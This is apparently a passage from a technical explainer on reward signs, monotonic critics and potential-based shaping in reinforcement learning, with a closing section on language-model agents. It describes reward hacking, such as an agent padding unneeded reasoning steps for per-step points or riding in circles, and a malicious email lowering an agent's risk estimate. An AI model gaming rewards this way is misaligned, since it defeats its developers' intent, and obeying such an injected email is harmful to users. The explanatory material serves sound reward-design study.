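Many reinforcement learning methods train a policy using a critic, a network that predicts future reward. In some tasks, we can prove whether that prediction should rise or fall as a given input increases. *Semantic-aware Transmission Scheduling* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies sensors that share too few wireless channels. At each step, a scheduler decides which sensors may transmit. The penalty rises with the age of each sensor's last successful message, because old data make the receiver's estimates worse.

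Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed action, the best achievable future reward never increases when a sensor's data are older. This is because, if the same transmissions succeed from then on, data that start out older stay at least as old until the next message arrives. The reward also can't increase when a channel that the scheduler is about to use gets worse. Chen and colleagues number channel states so that a higher number means more lost messages, and the opposite numbering would reverse the sign of this constraint.

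The critic has one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Weights from the ages and channel states to the hidden layer must be at least zero, and weights from the hidden layer to the output must be at most zero. Training enforces both constraints by clipping the weights. The scheduler's action enters through separate, unconstrained weights.

With six sensors and three channels, the sign-constrained critic led to an average estimation error about 15% lower than critics trained with a soft monotonicity penalty, while training with an unconstrained critic of the same size failed to converge. With 14 sensors and seven channels, the sign-constrained critic also failed to converge, and the soft penalties worked best, reducing the error by about 30% compared with no constraint. But in this larger task the critics with penalties had three hidden layers while the sign-constrained critic still had only one,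 and Chen and colleagues attribute its failure to this shallow design. A deeper monotonic architecture might have worked, but they considered the available ones too computationally demanding.

### Rewards that prolong or end an episode

The sign of a reward can change an agent's behavior even when nobody constrains its networks. Suppose a robot in a maze can reach the exit in 5 steps or wander until a time limit of 100 steps. If it gets +1 per step, its total reward is 5 for leaving and 100 for wandering. A bonus of 10 for reaching the exit raises the total for leaving to only 15, which is still far below 100. With −1 per step, the totals are −5 for leaving and −100 for wandering, so the robot learns to leave.

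A negative reward at each step doesn't specify how the episode should end. Suppose the exit is 20 steps away and gives a reward of 10, while a pit 2 steps away ends the episode with a penalty of 5. At −1 per step, the robot's total reward is 10 − 20 = −10 for reaching the exit and −5 − 2 = −7 for falling into the pit, so it does better by falling in. The step penalty and the pit penalty both have the sign a developer would expect, but their relative size is wrong.

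A reward formula that looks neutral can also fix the sign of an agent's reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than from the agent. The agent's reward increases with D, which favors actions that look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common formula for this reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive and another, log D, is always negative. Because the usual software gives zero reward after an episode ends, the positive formula also rewards survival, and the negative one also rewards stopping early.

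This bias can make an imitation method look better than it is. A reward for survival helps in a walking task where falling ends the episode, even if the discriminator has learned nothing about the expert, but it leads the agent to delay in a task that the expert finishes quickly. To correct this, Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a separate state and learn its reward from the expert's behavior instead of fixing it at zero.

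In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its environment and plans for the most reward. They defined death as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it gets zero reward. They proved that the agent avoids death if all other rewards are positive, because death is then the worst outcome, and seeks it if they are all negative, because death is then the best. Adding a constant to every reward before death can therefore turn an agent that seeks death into one that avoids it.

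### When adding a constant is harmless

In many settings, a constant changes nothing. Suppose an agent acts forever and γ is the discount factor. Adding c to every reward adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

to the total of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If every episode lasts exactly T steps and rewards aren't discounted, each total rises by cT. A chatbot that gets one reward per response is the case T = 1, which is why adding 4 points to every response in the painkiller example didn't affect their order.

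If the policy can influence how long an episode lasts, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c times the number of steps to the total, which rewards longer episodes when c is positive. In the maze, adding 2 to every step changes the reward from −1 to +1 and reverses the robot's best choice. The same applies to an agent that decides how many searches to run or how many steps of reasoning to write. If a developer gives 0.1 points for each correct step, the agent can score higher by adding correct steps that it doesn't need.

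The constant becomes harmless again if the agent keeps receiving it after the episode ends. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, receiving it forever has a discounted value of 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. A developer can therefore avoid favoring longer episodes by adding 0.1 to the reward at every step before the last and 10 at the last step, however the episode ends.

### Potential-based shaping

That payment is an example of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Developers often add small rewards for progress, because an agent that gets a reward only at the end may rarely find it. These added rewards can backfire. Ng and colleagues cite an agent that got a reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and learned to ride in circles.

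Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of every final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so no policy gains on another and the best policy under the original reward stays the best. Riding in a circle earns nothing when γ = 1, since the reward for approaching the goal cancels against the penalty for leaving it.

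The signs of individual shaping rewards can mislead an auditor. In the maze, let the potential be minus the distance to the exit, with γ = 1. A robot that starts 10 steps away and walks straight to the exit collects +1 ten times. Another robot from the same start collects 7 points walking to a pit 3 steps from the exit, then falls in. Because the pit ends the episode, its potential must be zero, so the fall earns 0 − (−3) = 3 points. Both robots therefore get 10 extra points in total. Removing the 3 points for the fall would change the comparison between the two routes, even though a reward for falling into a pit looks like a mistake. An auditor has to check the sum over a whole episode, because a rule that harmful events may never earn a positive term would break the guarantee.

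Shaping also preserves mistakes in the original reward, so if falling into the pit was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterwards. The theorem concerns optimal and near-optimal policies, so an agent that stops training early may behave differently with shaping than without it.

### What a language-model agent lacks

The grid controller depends on ordering states by frequency and actions by the size of the power cut. A language-model agent that manages someone's email reads text and chooses between actions such as replying, deleting a message and asking the user. Neither the text nor the actions have a natural order, so "a higher state leads to a higher action" has no meaning until a developer defines an order for both.

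A developer could make a narrow part of an agent's behavior monotonic. For example, the agent could estimate the risk of each proposed action, then act at once, ask the user or refuse. A monotonic rule would guarantee that a higher risk estimate never leads to less caution. The rule would be easy to build and audit, but the estimate would still come from an unconstrained network. A malicious email that lowered the estimate could therefore get a harmful action approved without violating the rule.

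Teams of language-model agents can also face the problem from the matrix game. Suppose two coding agents maintain programs that exchange data, and both could switch to a better data format. The software improves if both switch but breaks if only one does. Whether switching is the better action depends on what the other agent does, so no fixed ranking of each agent's own actions is right. Unlike QMIX's agents, these agents can message each other before acting.

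The most important difference is that engineers know the grid's equations, at least approximately. They can use those equations to prove, from a property of the controller's curve, that the grid settles. Cooper and colleagues' monotonic layers from 2026 impose an order on a language model's hidden states but come with no similar account of what happens after the model acts. Because there are no reliable equations for how people, websites and other programs respond to an agent, a developer can prove that the agent becomes more cautious as its risk estimate rises, but not that the extra caution prevents bad outcomes.
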